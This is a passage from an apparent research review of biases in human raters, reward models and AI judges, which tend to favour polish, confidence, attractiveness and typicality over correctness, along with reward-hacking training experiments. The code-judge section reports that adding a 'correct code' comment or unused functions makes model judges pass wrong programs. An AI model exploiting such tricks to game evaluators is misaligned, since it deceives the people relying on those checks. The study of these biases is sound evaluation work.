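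The effect may be specific to one generation of models. Miller and colleagues used faces from StyleGAN2, an older type of generator, and tested only white faces. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports the opposite result with a diffusion model, a newer type of generator, and a more racially varied set of faces. Its participants judged real faces to be real more often than they did generated ones. It also cites evidence that closeness to the average face does not reliably predict how real a generated face looks. In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, human-made images also had a higher average realism rating than AI-generated ones (4.22 versus 3.58 out of 5).

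Attractiveness may affect these judgments separately. Mannering and colleagues describe an experiment by Makowski and colleagues in which every face was real, but participants believed some were artificial. The more attractive participants found a face, the more real they thought it was. A rater trying to reward realism could therefore still reward attractiveness.

### Ease of reading and perceived truth

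*Processing fluency* is the feeling of ease or effort that accompanies mental work such as perceiving, recalling or deciding. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of recognizing a stimulus, from conceptual fluency, the ease of working out its meaning. A legible font helps with perceptual fluency, and a well-organized explanation helps with conceptual fluency.

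Making a statement easier to read can make people more likely to judge it true without making them better at telling true from false. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people judged true and false factual statements shown in black or yellow type on a white background. They called the hard-to-read yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones true more often than that, whether or not the statements were correct.

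The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* lists related results. People judged rhyming aphorisms to be more accurate than non-rhyming ones. They found drawings prettier when they were easier to perceive, for instance because they contrasted with the background. When exercise instructions were in a hard-to-read font, readers expected the exercise to take more time and skill, and were less willing to try it.

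These experiments mostly use simple material and give raters little besides fluency to judge by. A rater comparing two long AI answers has more evidence about their accuracy and may know the subject. Fluency is a plausible cause of a preference for polish, but its effect on ratings of AI outputs needs to be measured separately.

### Confident tone and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes. They instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Paid online workers, who couldn't see these instructions, then marked errors in the answers. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

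The workers missed many factual errors, as well as places where an answer misrepresented information in the user's request. They missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The workers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers marked fewer. The researchers suggest that cautious answers were more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

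Complex language did not have the same effect. The workers estimated about as many factual errors in the more complex answers as in the simpler ones, although the researchers found fewer in the more complex ones. The comparison relies on the researchers' own labels, which they concede are not strictly unbiased.

In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues examined which errors lower an overall rating. One group of workers scored 900 outputs from 1 to 5, and another marked ten types of error in the same outputs. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and distortions of what the user had written lowered it much less.

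Raters may care more about accuracy than this result suggests. The error labels came from workers who miss errors, and unreliable labels make any effect look smaller. The raters may also have missed the errors that those workers marked. Under either explanation, the overall score carries little information about factual accuracy, and a reward model trained on such scores would learn little about it.

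Asking raters about accuracy separately may not solve the problem. As a test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. Such an answer can be entirely true, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the question. Workers still marked these answers as less factual and more self-contradictory. Their general impression of an answer seems to have influenced their specific ratings.

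Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but this may be because good answers sound more confident. Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. That fits the idea that training on ratings increases assertiveness, but the models differed in many other ways.

Structure and a professional tone can also sway readers. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) showed 99 people pairs of articles that debunked false claims about COVID-19. A professional fact-checker had written one article in each pair and a language model the other. The articles were of similar length, and the readers did not know that AI was involved. In 495 comparisons, readers favoured the model's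 article 308 times for clarity, 307 for completeness and 306 for persuasiveness, or about 62% for each. The near-identical totals may be another sign that readers judged all three qualities from a single general impression.

Readers praised the models' focused structure, neutral tone and professional appearance. But in the larger collection from which the pairs were drawn, the models' articles scored as harder to read on standard formulas based on word and sentence length. The sense of clarity therefore probably came more from organization than from simple language. The models' articles also used less evidence, according to automated measures.

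Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the articles were correct, so the readers may have chosen well. But the researchers report that citing reputable sources made the models' articles seem professional, even when the citations were wrong or did not exist. Readers could have discovered these errors only by looking up the sources.

### Wrong answers to programming questions

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared raters' choices with a direct check of correctness. They gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and compared its answers with the accepted human ones. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% to be verbose.

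Twelve programmers then compared answers from the two sources. They overlooked misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, and they preferred its answers 35% of the time. When Kabir and colleagues asked why they had preferred answers that were wrong, the programmers mentioned comprehensiveness and articulate language.

The programmers still preferred the human answers overall and rated them higher for correctness and quality. They sometimes chose a more polished answer over a better one, but more often they chose the better one. Twelve people are also too few to estimate percentages precisely.

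ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so the 52% error rate doesn't describe current models. The rate at which readers miss errors may not have improved in the same way, because it depends on the readers as well as the model. It could even rise if newer models make fewer but subtler mistakes. In the theory of amplification, raters can offset a mild preference for polish by almost always rejecting obvious errors, but they can't reject errors they overlook.

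The study covers written answers about programming. Judging a complete program may be harder, because a fault like the one in the clinic's import tool appears only when the program reaches a record it can't read.

### Studies in which substance mattered more

Users of AI health coaches seemed to care more about substance than style. In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 31 people talk to five coaches about everyday problems such as poor sleep. Participants ranked the coaches overall, on aspects of substance such as understanding the user's situation and giving relevant advice, and on aspects of style such as tone, empathy and length. The overall ranking matched the ranking on substance. The coach in last place had instructions to be motivational, but it kept asking questions, and users complained that it lacked substance.

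However, the coaches' average results for substance correlated only slightly more strongly with their overall results than those for style did (about 0.98 versus 0.93). With only five coaches, that difference means little. A "realistic and engaging" personality was also among the strongest predictors of satisfaction, while setting specific, measurable goals did not predict it.

Srinivas and colleagues measured substance as users perceived it. They did not test whether the advice was correct or worked, and a pleasant manner may have improved users' opinion of it. Their result does suggest that polish can't make up for a failure users experience directly, such as a coach never giving advice, but users may not notice a false citation.

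The other contrary result comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's entries, which search a large collection of documents and write reports with citations. Human assessors compared two of these systems on 17 topics and favoured the same one on 13 (p = 0.006). The favoured system covered 82% of the items the organizers had listed as relevant, against 89% for the other system.

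The favoured reports were also shorter, averaging 805 words against 951, and scored as easier to read on every topic under a standard formula. The preference was not significantly stronger on topics where the readability gap was wider (a correlation of 0.27, p = 0.30), and differences in length did not predict it either (−0.15, p = 0.56), so these results do not establish that assessors gave up coverage for readability.

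This is only weak evidence against an effect of readability. With 17 topics, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. Because one system was always easier to read, the data also can't separate the effect of readability from that of other differences between the two systems. Zendel and colleagues still consider readability a plausible contributor. Coverage is also different from accuracy.

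### What expertise changes

Trained readers can reject prose that other people like. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three AI models and writers with master's-level training in creative writing to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

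The results on writing quality are odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. The percentages below are the equivalent shares of choices for the AI passage.

| Readers | AI with instructions and examples only | AI further trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

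General readers leaned towards the ordinary AI prose, while trained writers rejected it about three times out of four. After the AI was further trained on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its prose. The trained writers therefore seem to have disliked habits that the extra training removed, including clichés, rather than AI writing as such. However, measured features of style explained only 16.4% of the link between how detectable text was as AI-written and how much trained writers disliked it.

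The passages were literary, so the experiment measures taste and resemblance to an author's style, not accuracy about the world. It does show that the choice of raters can reverse the training signal. General readers hardly agreed on quality. Their agreement was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. The general readers' votes still leaned towards the AI, and collecting more votes from the same kind of reader would not remove that lean.

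Experts also like some kinds of polish. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked 20 researchers in language technology to compare paragraphs from scientific papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had improved. On a scale from −2 to 2, the improved versions led by 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement. The lead for trustworthiness was only 0.08 and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), so these readers liked the polished text without clearly trusting it more. In the larger set of passages from which these came, the model often removed references, which makes the claims harder to check.

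Recognizing machine-written text may also change what experts choose. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 annotators experienced with language models. On average, they told human from machine text with 87.6% accuracy. Ten annotators also stated which texts they preferred, and chose the human text about half the time. They generally preferred human text when they could identify it, but chose machine text at least two thirds of the time on collections where they often couldn't tell the two apart.

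Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators favour writing they recognize as human. The same skill may instead help annotators both identify machine text and notice its faults. The human texts contained more exact figures, names, dates and places, while the machine texts were more generic. An annotator who looks for such details has a good reason to prefer the human version.

Expertise helps less when the fault isn't visible in the output. A trained writer can see a cliché on the page, but the programmers in the Stack Overflow study overlooked many errors in their own field. Visual professionals in *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* rated both AI and human-made images as more realistic than other people did, but their training did not significantly change the gap between their ratings of the two.

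### What time and instructions change

More time might help raters look past polish, but the evidence is thin. In the study of faces by Mannering and colleagues, participants who took longer showed less bias towards attractiveness, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The study also did not control how long participants spent, so the slower ones may have been more careful. Zhou and colleagues accepted readers who spent more than five minutes on five pairs of articles, about 3,400 words in total. A reader who spent little more than five minutes would have had to skim and would have had no time to look up a citation.

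Asking raters about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference weakened their bias towards attractive faces (p = 0.028) but did not remove it. In the simulated leaderboard, attractive generated faces still led by 117 points under the fidelity instruction, compared with 131 under the aesthetic one.

The steps raters complete before choosing may matter more than the wording. ImageReward had the weakest correlation with attractiveness of the five reward models. Its annotators described and scored each image before ranking the images, which Mannering and colleagues think may have drawn attention to quality. But ImageReward also differs from the other models in its design and training images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the procedure.

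The TREC assessors used a different procedure for a second batch of 25 topics. Before comparing any reports, they listed facts from the source documents that a good answer should contain. This time the system with wider coverage scored higher, with 1125 rating points to 1049. The difference across topics was not significant (p = 0.110), and the two batches used different topics as well as different procedures. Running both procedures on the same topics would show whether listing the facts first leads assessors to reward coverage.

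## Audits of reward models and model judges

A reward model or model judge may reproduce human raters' preferences or introduce others. To test for this, an auditor changes one surface feature of an output, keeps the content fixed and checks whether the score changes. If the feature has no bearing on quality, the score should stay the same.

A stricter audit pairs a correct but plain output with an incorrect but polished one and counts how often the correct one scores higher. Guessing gives 50%, so a result far below that means polish outweighs correctness. A result near 50% is ambiguous, because a model that failed to detect the errors would also score about 50%, even with no preference for polish.

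Changing only one feature is hard because a longer answer usually contains more claims, and an edit that makes a face look sad may also darken the picture. The auditor also needs human choices on the same pairs. Without them, the auditor cannot tell whether a model that favours tidy lists is correctly predicting the choices of raters who also favour them.

### Requests for unattractive images

*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models favor conventionally beautiful images over images that follow the user's prompt. The researchers took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned images, and had a model rewrite each one to ask for two to four qualities that usually count as faults, such as bad lighting or a lack of detail. Image generators made one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten prompt. Each reward model then scored both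 pictures against the rewritten prompt.

The researchers used a large vision-language model to determine which picture was really the better match, and they dropped ties. Its ratings agreed well with people's (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Model | Type | Chose the better match |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Image-text matcher | 96.5% |
| CLIP | Image-text matcher | 91.3% |
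| GPT-5 Chat | Model judge | 85.3% |
| PickScore | Reward model | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Reward model | 76.2% |
| MPS | Reward model | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Reward model | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Reward model | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP had no training on human preferences, so their results show that the prompts were not too hard to understand. ImageReward started from BLIP, while PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 started from CLIP. Preference training therefore probably explains why these four did worse. Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL-7B, which the test did not include, so there is no baseline for it.

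The size of HPSv3's error depends on the request. When the prompt was for a noisy, low-quality picture with poor lighting, HPSv3 scored the matching picture 0.17 and the clean one 11.56.

The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the picture made from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in at least nine out of ten test pairs, so a metric that simply favoured ugly pictures would also have done well. The results are therefore better evidence of HPSv3's bias against such pictures than of BLIP's ability to match pictures to prompts.

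In a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues changed only the emotion on a face. They generated a happy face, edited it to look angry, fearful or sad, and scored both versions against a prompt that described the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the matching face higher 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, while BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. HPSv2 fell in between, at 70%, 64% and 88%, so the strength of the bias toward happy faces varies among preference models.

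The researchers found the same pattern in image generators. They tested DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev optimized for HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. It followed requests for happy faces but usually failed on negative emotions. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 optimized for PickScore also produced more conventionally attractive pictures than its base model, but its rate of matching the prompt did not clearly fall (p = 0.57).

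All these tests measure how faithfully the pictures follow their prompts. The pictures show no particular scene or person, so HPSv3's 38% doesn't mean it prefers false pictures to true ones.

### Real photographs and paintings

HPSv3 might be better prepared for real pictures than other reward models because Ma and colleagues trained it partly on comparisons involving 57,759 photographs from the internet. They describe these photographs as an upper bound on image quality. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and generators made new images from the captions, so annotators could compare a photograph with generated images that had the same caption.

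However, every photograph had passed the aesthetic filter. When such a photograph beats a generated image, the reward model can learn that beautiful photographs are good. It learns little about plain or damaged photographs that record a scene accurately.

Guo and colleagues tested HPSv3 on photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects. The photographs came from AVA, a dataset built from photography websites, where such effects are more likely to be intentional. Automatic filtering left 2,928 photographs. A model wrote two captions for each, one describing the content and style and the other only the content. An image generator then produced a clean picture from the content-only caption.

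HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption that named the style. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for deliberate blur and for extreme exposure, and 13.2 for effects that imitate damaged film or other analogue media. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 5.9-point lead means a probability of more than 99% that the clean picture is preferred. HPSv3 also estimates the uncertainty of each score, which would lower that figure.

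This test mixes prompt faithfulness with HPSv3's treatment of real pictures. The caption specifies the blur or grain, so a low score for the photograph is a failure of prompt faithfulness. The result also shows that being real does not keep a picture from scoring low when it lacks conventional polish. To isolate the treatment of real pictures, an auditor could score both images against the content-only caption. That still would not test fidelity, because the generated picture isn't meant to show the actual scene in the photograph.

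Real paintings scored poorly too. Guo and colleagues used HPSv3 to score about 10,000 of them against model-written captions. The average was 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of 12 on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. Bad captions do not explain the result, because BLIP's match score for the paintings and their captions was 0.996 and fell to 0.086 when the researchers shuffled the captions.

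HPSv3 does not rank real paintings near the top, as a measure of realism should, because its score depends more on whether a picture suits current taste. The leaderboard ranking is only approximate because the generators worked from different prompts.

### Typical but wrong images

A picture can also score higher because its subject is typical. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests for this with ProtoBias, a benchmark of 45,400 pairs of generated images in which the correct picture is less typical than the wrong one.

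In one example, the prompt asks for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The picture that matches the prompt shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but the branch is wrong. Any animal fits the prompt, so the cockroach is as good an answer as the cat.

ProtoBias has 18,397 picture pairs for animals, 12,984 for objects and 14,019 for people. For people, "typical" means the picture fits a common stereotype linking religion, nationality or sexual orientation with a trait such as wealth or intellect. The correct and wrong pictures scored almost the same on two automatic measures of image quality, so the benchmark tests typicality bias separately from visual polish. It measures faithfulness to the prompt rather than fidelity to the world.

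Roy and colleagues compared automatic metrics with six human annotators on 900 of the pairs, 300 from each group. They counted a metric as failing on a pair if it scored the wrong picture at least as high as the correct one, and the annotators as failing if a majority did not choose the correct picture.

| Rater | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 9% | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 49% | 46% |
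| ImageReward | 48% | 52% | 38% |
| VQAScore | 49% | 53% | 45% |
| AlignScore | 49% | 66% | 68% |
| BLIPv2Score | 67% | 61% | 57% |
| PickScore | 68% | 66% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 62% | 68% |
| CLIPScore | 75% | 72% | 68% |
| HPSv2 | 75% | 62% | 62% |

A metric that merely overlooked the wrong detail would fail about half the time, so failure rates of around 70% are good evidence that a metric favours the typical picture. GPT-5, ImageReward and VQAScore fail nearly 50% of the time, so they may have missed the detail without favouring the typical subject. Ties also count as failures, which could raise the rate for a judge that gives whole-number scores.

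CLIP failed about as often as the reward models built on it. The bias in PickScore and HPSv2 may therefore have come mostly from CLIP's original training on images and captions, not from human ratings. CLIP did much better on the requests for unattractive images, where the prompt stated the unusual quality. In ProtoBias, the prompt doesn't mention a cockroach, and the error is a small background detail.

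Roy and colleagues also trained a scorer on pairs of this kind. It failed on 2% to 9% of the test pairs, fewer than people did. But its choices agreed only weakly with people's (kappa of 0.18 to 0.23), so it may have learned patterns specific to the benchmark.

### Style against correctness in text

Audits of text can test fidelity to the world more directly, because an auditor can put a factual error into an answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,327 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognizing the stronger writer. People checked the facts in the chat answers. The code was checked with unit tests and the mathematics against known solutions.

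Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in "easy" comparisons, the same style in "normal" ones, and the less elaborate style in "hard" ones.

In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a short, correct answer about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to the same wrong answer with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

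| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0 | 88.4% | 66.5% | 33.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested. Converted to log-odds, its results suggest that a more elaborate style helped an answer about as much as being correct did. Its accuracy was lowest on hard comparisons in code (30.7%) and mathematics (28.4%), where it chose the wrong but more elaborate answer about seven times in ten. A preference for elaborate style is common but not inevitable, since some models did better than chance on hard comparisons and SOLAR leaned slightly towards plainer answers.

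Scoring each quality separately did not solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives correctness and verbosity their own scores, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety category. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Human raters had similar difficulty when Hosking and colleagues asked them to judge accuracy separately from overall quality.

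These scores date from 2024, and developers have since released new reward models. Papers still use RM-Bench, but not all of them report the hard comparisons separately. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports the three difficulty levels separately, while *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) averages over them. An average can hide a bias towards style, as the Skywork model's 70.1% does. *One Bias After Another* (2026) audited five reward models, including the leader on the newer benchmark RewardBench 2, and still found biases that needed correction.

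### Five surface features and human preference

RM-Bench doesn't show whether people would make the same mistakes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared models with people on five features:

- length, or padding an answer with extra words
- structure, such as turning prose into a list
- jargon, or unnecessary technical terms
- sycophancy, or praising and agreeing with the user
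- vagueness, or making many general claims instead of a few specific ones

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, to keep traces of the rewriting process from affecting the result. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

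The audit covered three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preferences. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1%.

Reward models differed from people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure, because people also liked lists. People chose sycophantic answers about 50% of the time and reward models did so about as often, but model judges chose them about 75% to 85% of the time.

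To look for a source of the reward models' preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection. When only one of two answers was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Training had apparently turned slight patterns in the data into much more consistent preferences in the reward models.

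Part of this gap arises because a win rate doesn't measure how far apart two scores are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.18. But if two answers are otherwise identical, that difference is enough for the one with jargon to win every time, so a reward model that had learned the annotators' preference exactly could choose jargon in nearly 100% of the rewritten pairs. This has its full effect when a developer picks the best of several samples, but the effect of training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the difference.

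Disagreement rates also need careful interpretation. If people split evenly on a feature, a model that always makes the same choice will disagree with them half the time. This may explain why the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of sycophancy pairs even though they chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did.

The researchers then trained the reward models further to reduce this bias. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. These pairs taught the models that the feature doesn't make a worse answer better. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

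Most of the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 percentage points) and jargon (down 17.1), while length improved less (down 3.4). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so the repair made them favour the features too little. An auditor therefore needs to measure human preference before deciding that a model's preference is a fault. For structure, however, matching human preference may itself be a problem, since people may prefer a list even when it is no more accurate.

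### Predictable writing

Model judges usually go through the same kinds of training as the models they grade. If that training makes a model write more predictably, it might also make it favour predictable writing as a judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tests this by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each stage of training. At every stage, the model wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs written by the other family.

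Training made the stories more predictable, as measured with a base model from the other family. It lowered their surprisal per token (the negative logarithm of the probability that the base model gave each token) by 7.0% to 9.2% for OLMo-2 and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr.

When the models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one barely differed from the base model's. The estimated increase was always less than one percentage point, though the data don't rule out a rise of about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories before any training on instructions or preferences.

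Other tendencies grew more after training. When asked which story was more creative, judges in both families gave more weight to length and more often favoured the story in a particular position. When asked which story was better, Zephyr showed a stronger preference for longer stories, and OLMo-2 showed a stronger preference for shorter ones.

After training, no judge reliably rated a story as more "creative" than the same words in random order. The two base models did so 95% and 88% of the time, but one trained Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. When asked which version was "better", every judge preferred the intact story at least 88% of the time.

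These results are some evidence against the idea that training on preferences gives judges a strong typicality bias. They come from small models and fiction written from ten prompts, so they provide little evidence about how a large judge would treat an unusual but true claim. The pairs also mixed stories from different training stages, so the effect of predictability is hard to separate from that of other changes in the writing.

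A follow-up tried to vary only how predictable the stories were, but raising the writing model's randomness also made some of them stop making sense. The two authors rated eight pairs blind and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge with the same preference might be favouring stories that make sense.

### Comments and names in code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether surface features change a model judge's verdict on a program. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 beginners' contest problems, each with two human-written programs, one correct and one that produced wrong answers. They removed all comments from the programs. Six model judges read the task and the program and decided whether the program was correct, without a reference solution or supplied tests.

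The researchers then made six kinds of change that don't affect what a program does. The table shows the share of Python programs that GPT-4o judged correct.

| Change to the program | Correct programs passed | Wrong programs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
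| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% |

A comment stating that a program is correct helps the program more when it is wrong. The effect was larger for some judges. In Python, the comment raised the share of wrong programs that Llama 3.1 70B passed from 16.5% to 41.9%. The green tick in the clinic's import program is a similar claim, although the clinic's staff saw it on a screen rather than in the code.

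Comments describing a different task had the most consistent large effect, shifting accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points across judges and languages. The average shift was 5.6 points for comments implying that a beginner wrote the code, 4.3 for random variable names and 3.1 for an unused function. Comments implying that an expert wrote the code usually had little effect. Average shifts were similar across the five languages, ranging from 7.4 to 8.0 points.

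Further tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash suggest that added length can help a program pass. Adding eight unused functions raised the share of wrong Python programs the judge passed from 36.5% to about 53%. Longer random variable names also made the judge more lenient. These changes make a program harder for a person to read, so the judge was not rewarding polish in the ordinary sense. It may have treated length or apparent complexity as a sign of skill.

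Larger judges were no more resistant to code comments overall. Comments describing a different task shifted accuracy by 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o mini, and by 19.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.7 for the 8B version. However, the comment "correct code" shifted the larger Llama model's accuracy slightly less than the smaller one's (24.7 points against 28.7).

Moon and colleagues did not test why larger models did no better. One possible reason is that a larger model reads comments more closely and gives them more weight as evidence of what the program does. A judge must also trace the code well enough to overrule a comment, and greater general ability may not ensure that it does. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

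The researchers also prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving its verdict. The average shift fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 for wrong ones, but accuracy on the unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to about 67%. All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so the error rates don't describe current models.

### Copied, exaggerated and added biases

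To find where a bias came from, an auditor would compare the choices that people, the trained model, and the same model before preference training make on the same pairs. Few audits have all three sets of choices, so most explanations of a bias's source remain tentative.

Models seem to copy a human bias when it is strong and consistent in the ratings. Examples are the preference for lists and the preference for attractive faces, which Mannering and colleagues found in people and in reward models but not in CLIP. HPSv3's treatment of unattractive images may be another. On Ma and colleagues' own test set, HPSv3 predicted annotators' choices with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for HPSv2, but it did much worse than HPSv2 when prompts asked for unattractive images.

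Filtering the ratings can exaggerate a bias. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues accepted only annotators who agreed with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Of the pairs these annotators compared, they kept only those with an agreement level above 95% for training. If annotators agree about glossy pictures but split over unconventional ones, this filter discards the pairs they split over, and the training data shows a more uniform taste than the annotators had. Guo and colleagues make this objection, though nobody has retrained HPSv3 without the filter to measure its effect.

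Models also seem more likely to exaggerate a feature's importance when they can't judge the content. In RM-Bench, style misled reward models most in mathematics and code, where they had the most trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. A feature only slightly related to quality then becomes the best available clue. Jargon and vagueness may have gained their influence this way.

Some biases have no clear human source. People usually chose the correct picture in ProtoBias, while CLIP and several reward models usually chose the typical one. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that some biases in language reward models come from pretraining. Better human ratings might do little to remove a bias that was present before the model saw any ratings. The leniency towards random variable names also seems to come from the model judges rather than from people, but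 Moon and colleagues did not have people judge the same programs.

Reward models can also disagree about what looks good. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used nine of them to train models that fill in missing parts of images. From sample outputs, they concluded that HPSv2 favours bright, detailed and vivid pictures, while PickScore favours dim, simple and muted ones. But Ma and colleagues found that selecting images with PickScore produced excessive colour saturation. Neither group varied colour alone, so the direction of PickScore's bias is uncertain.

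Shen and colleagues got more balanced pictures by averaging the rankings of all nine models. Averaging can cancel biases that point in different directions, but not ones the models share, such as the preference for attractive faces.

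## Training experiments: what optimizing for ratings does to outputs

A training experiment trains a generator on a reward and compares its outputs before and after. If two runs differ only in the reward, the reward is the likely cause of any difference in their outputs. An audit can show that a reward model scores bright colours too highly, but not how training on that score will change the generator.

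Such an experiment can also help explain why fidelity falls as the score rises. If people prefer the new outputs, the score predicted their choices correctly, and the loss of fidelity comes from what people like or fail to check. If they like the new outputs less, the learned score is wrong. This test needs fresh human judgments of the trained model's outputs, which few of the image experiments collected.

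### Saturated colours and broken objects

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards for up to about 3,000 steps. HPSv2 supplied a human preference score. Grounding DINO, an object detector, checked for the requested objects. ORM, a vision-language model, was tuned to judge whether the image matched the prompt.

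Each reward mostly improved the qualities it measured. Training on HPSv2 raised preference and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for correct objects and prompt match. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM did the reverse. PickScore and two other scores not used in training did not improve steadily under any reward. The scores of the model trained on HPSv2 alone began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

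Training on HPSv2 also produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours that became oversaturated, and adding Grounding DINO to the reward did not fix the oversaturation. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM alone produced plainer scenes centred on the requested objects. The researchers found broken structure under every reward, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

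Training may not have caused all of these structural faults, since Hong and colleagues report only that no reward reduced them. To see why the faults remained, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, and people had judged one clean and the other faulty. The researchers then checked which image each scorer preferred, counting a tie as half right.

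| Scorer | Preferred clean image | Tie | Preferred faulty image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
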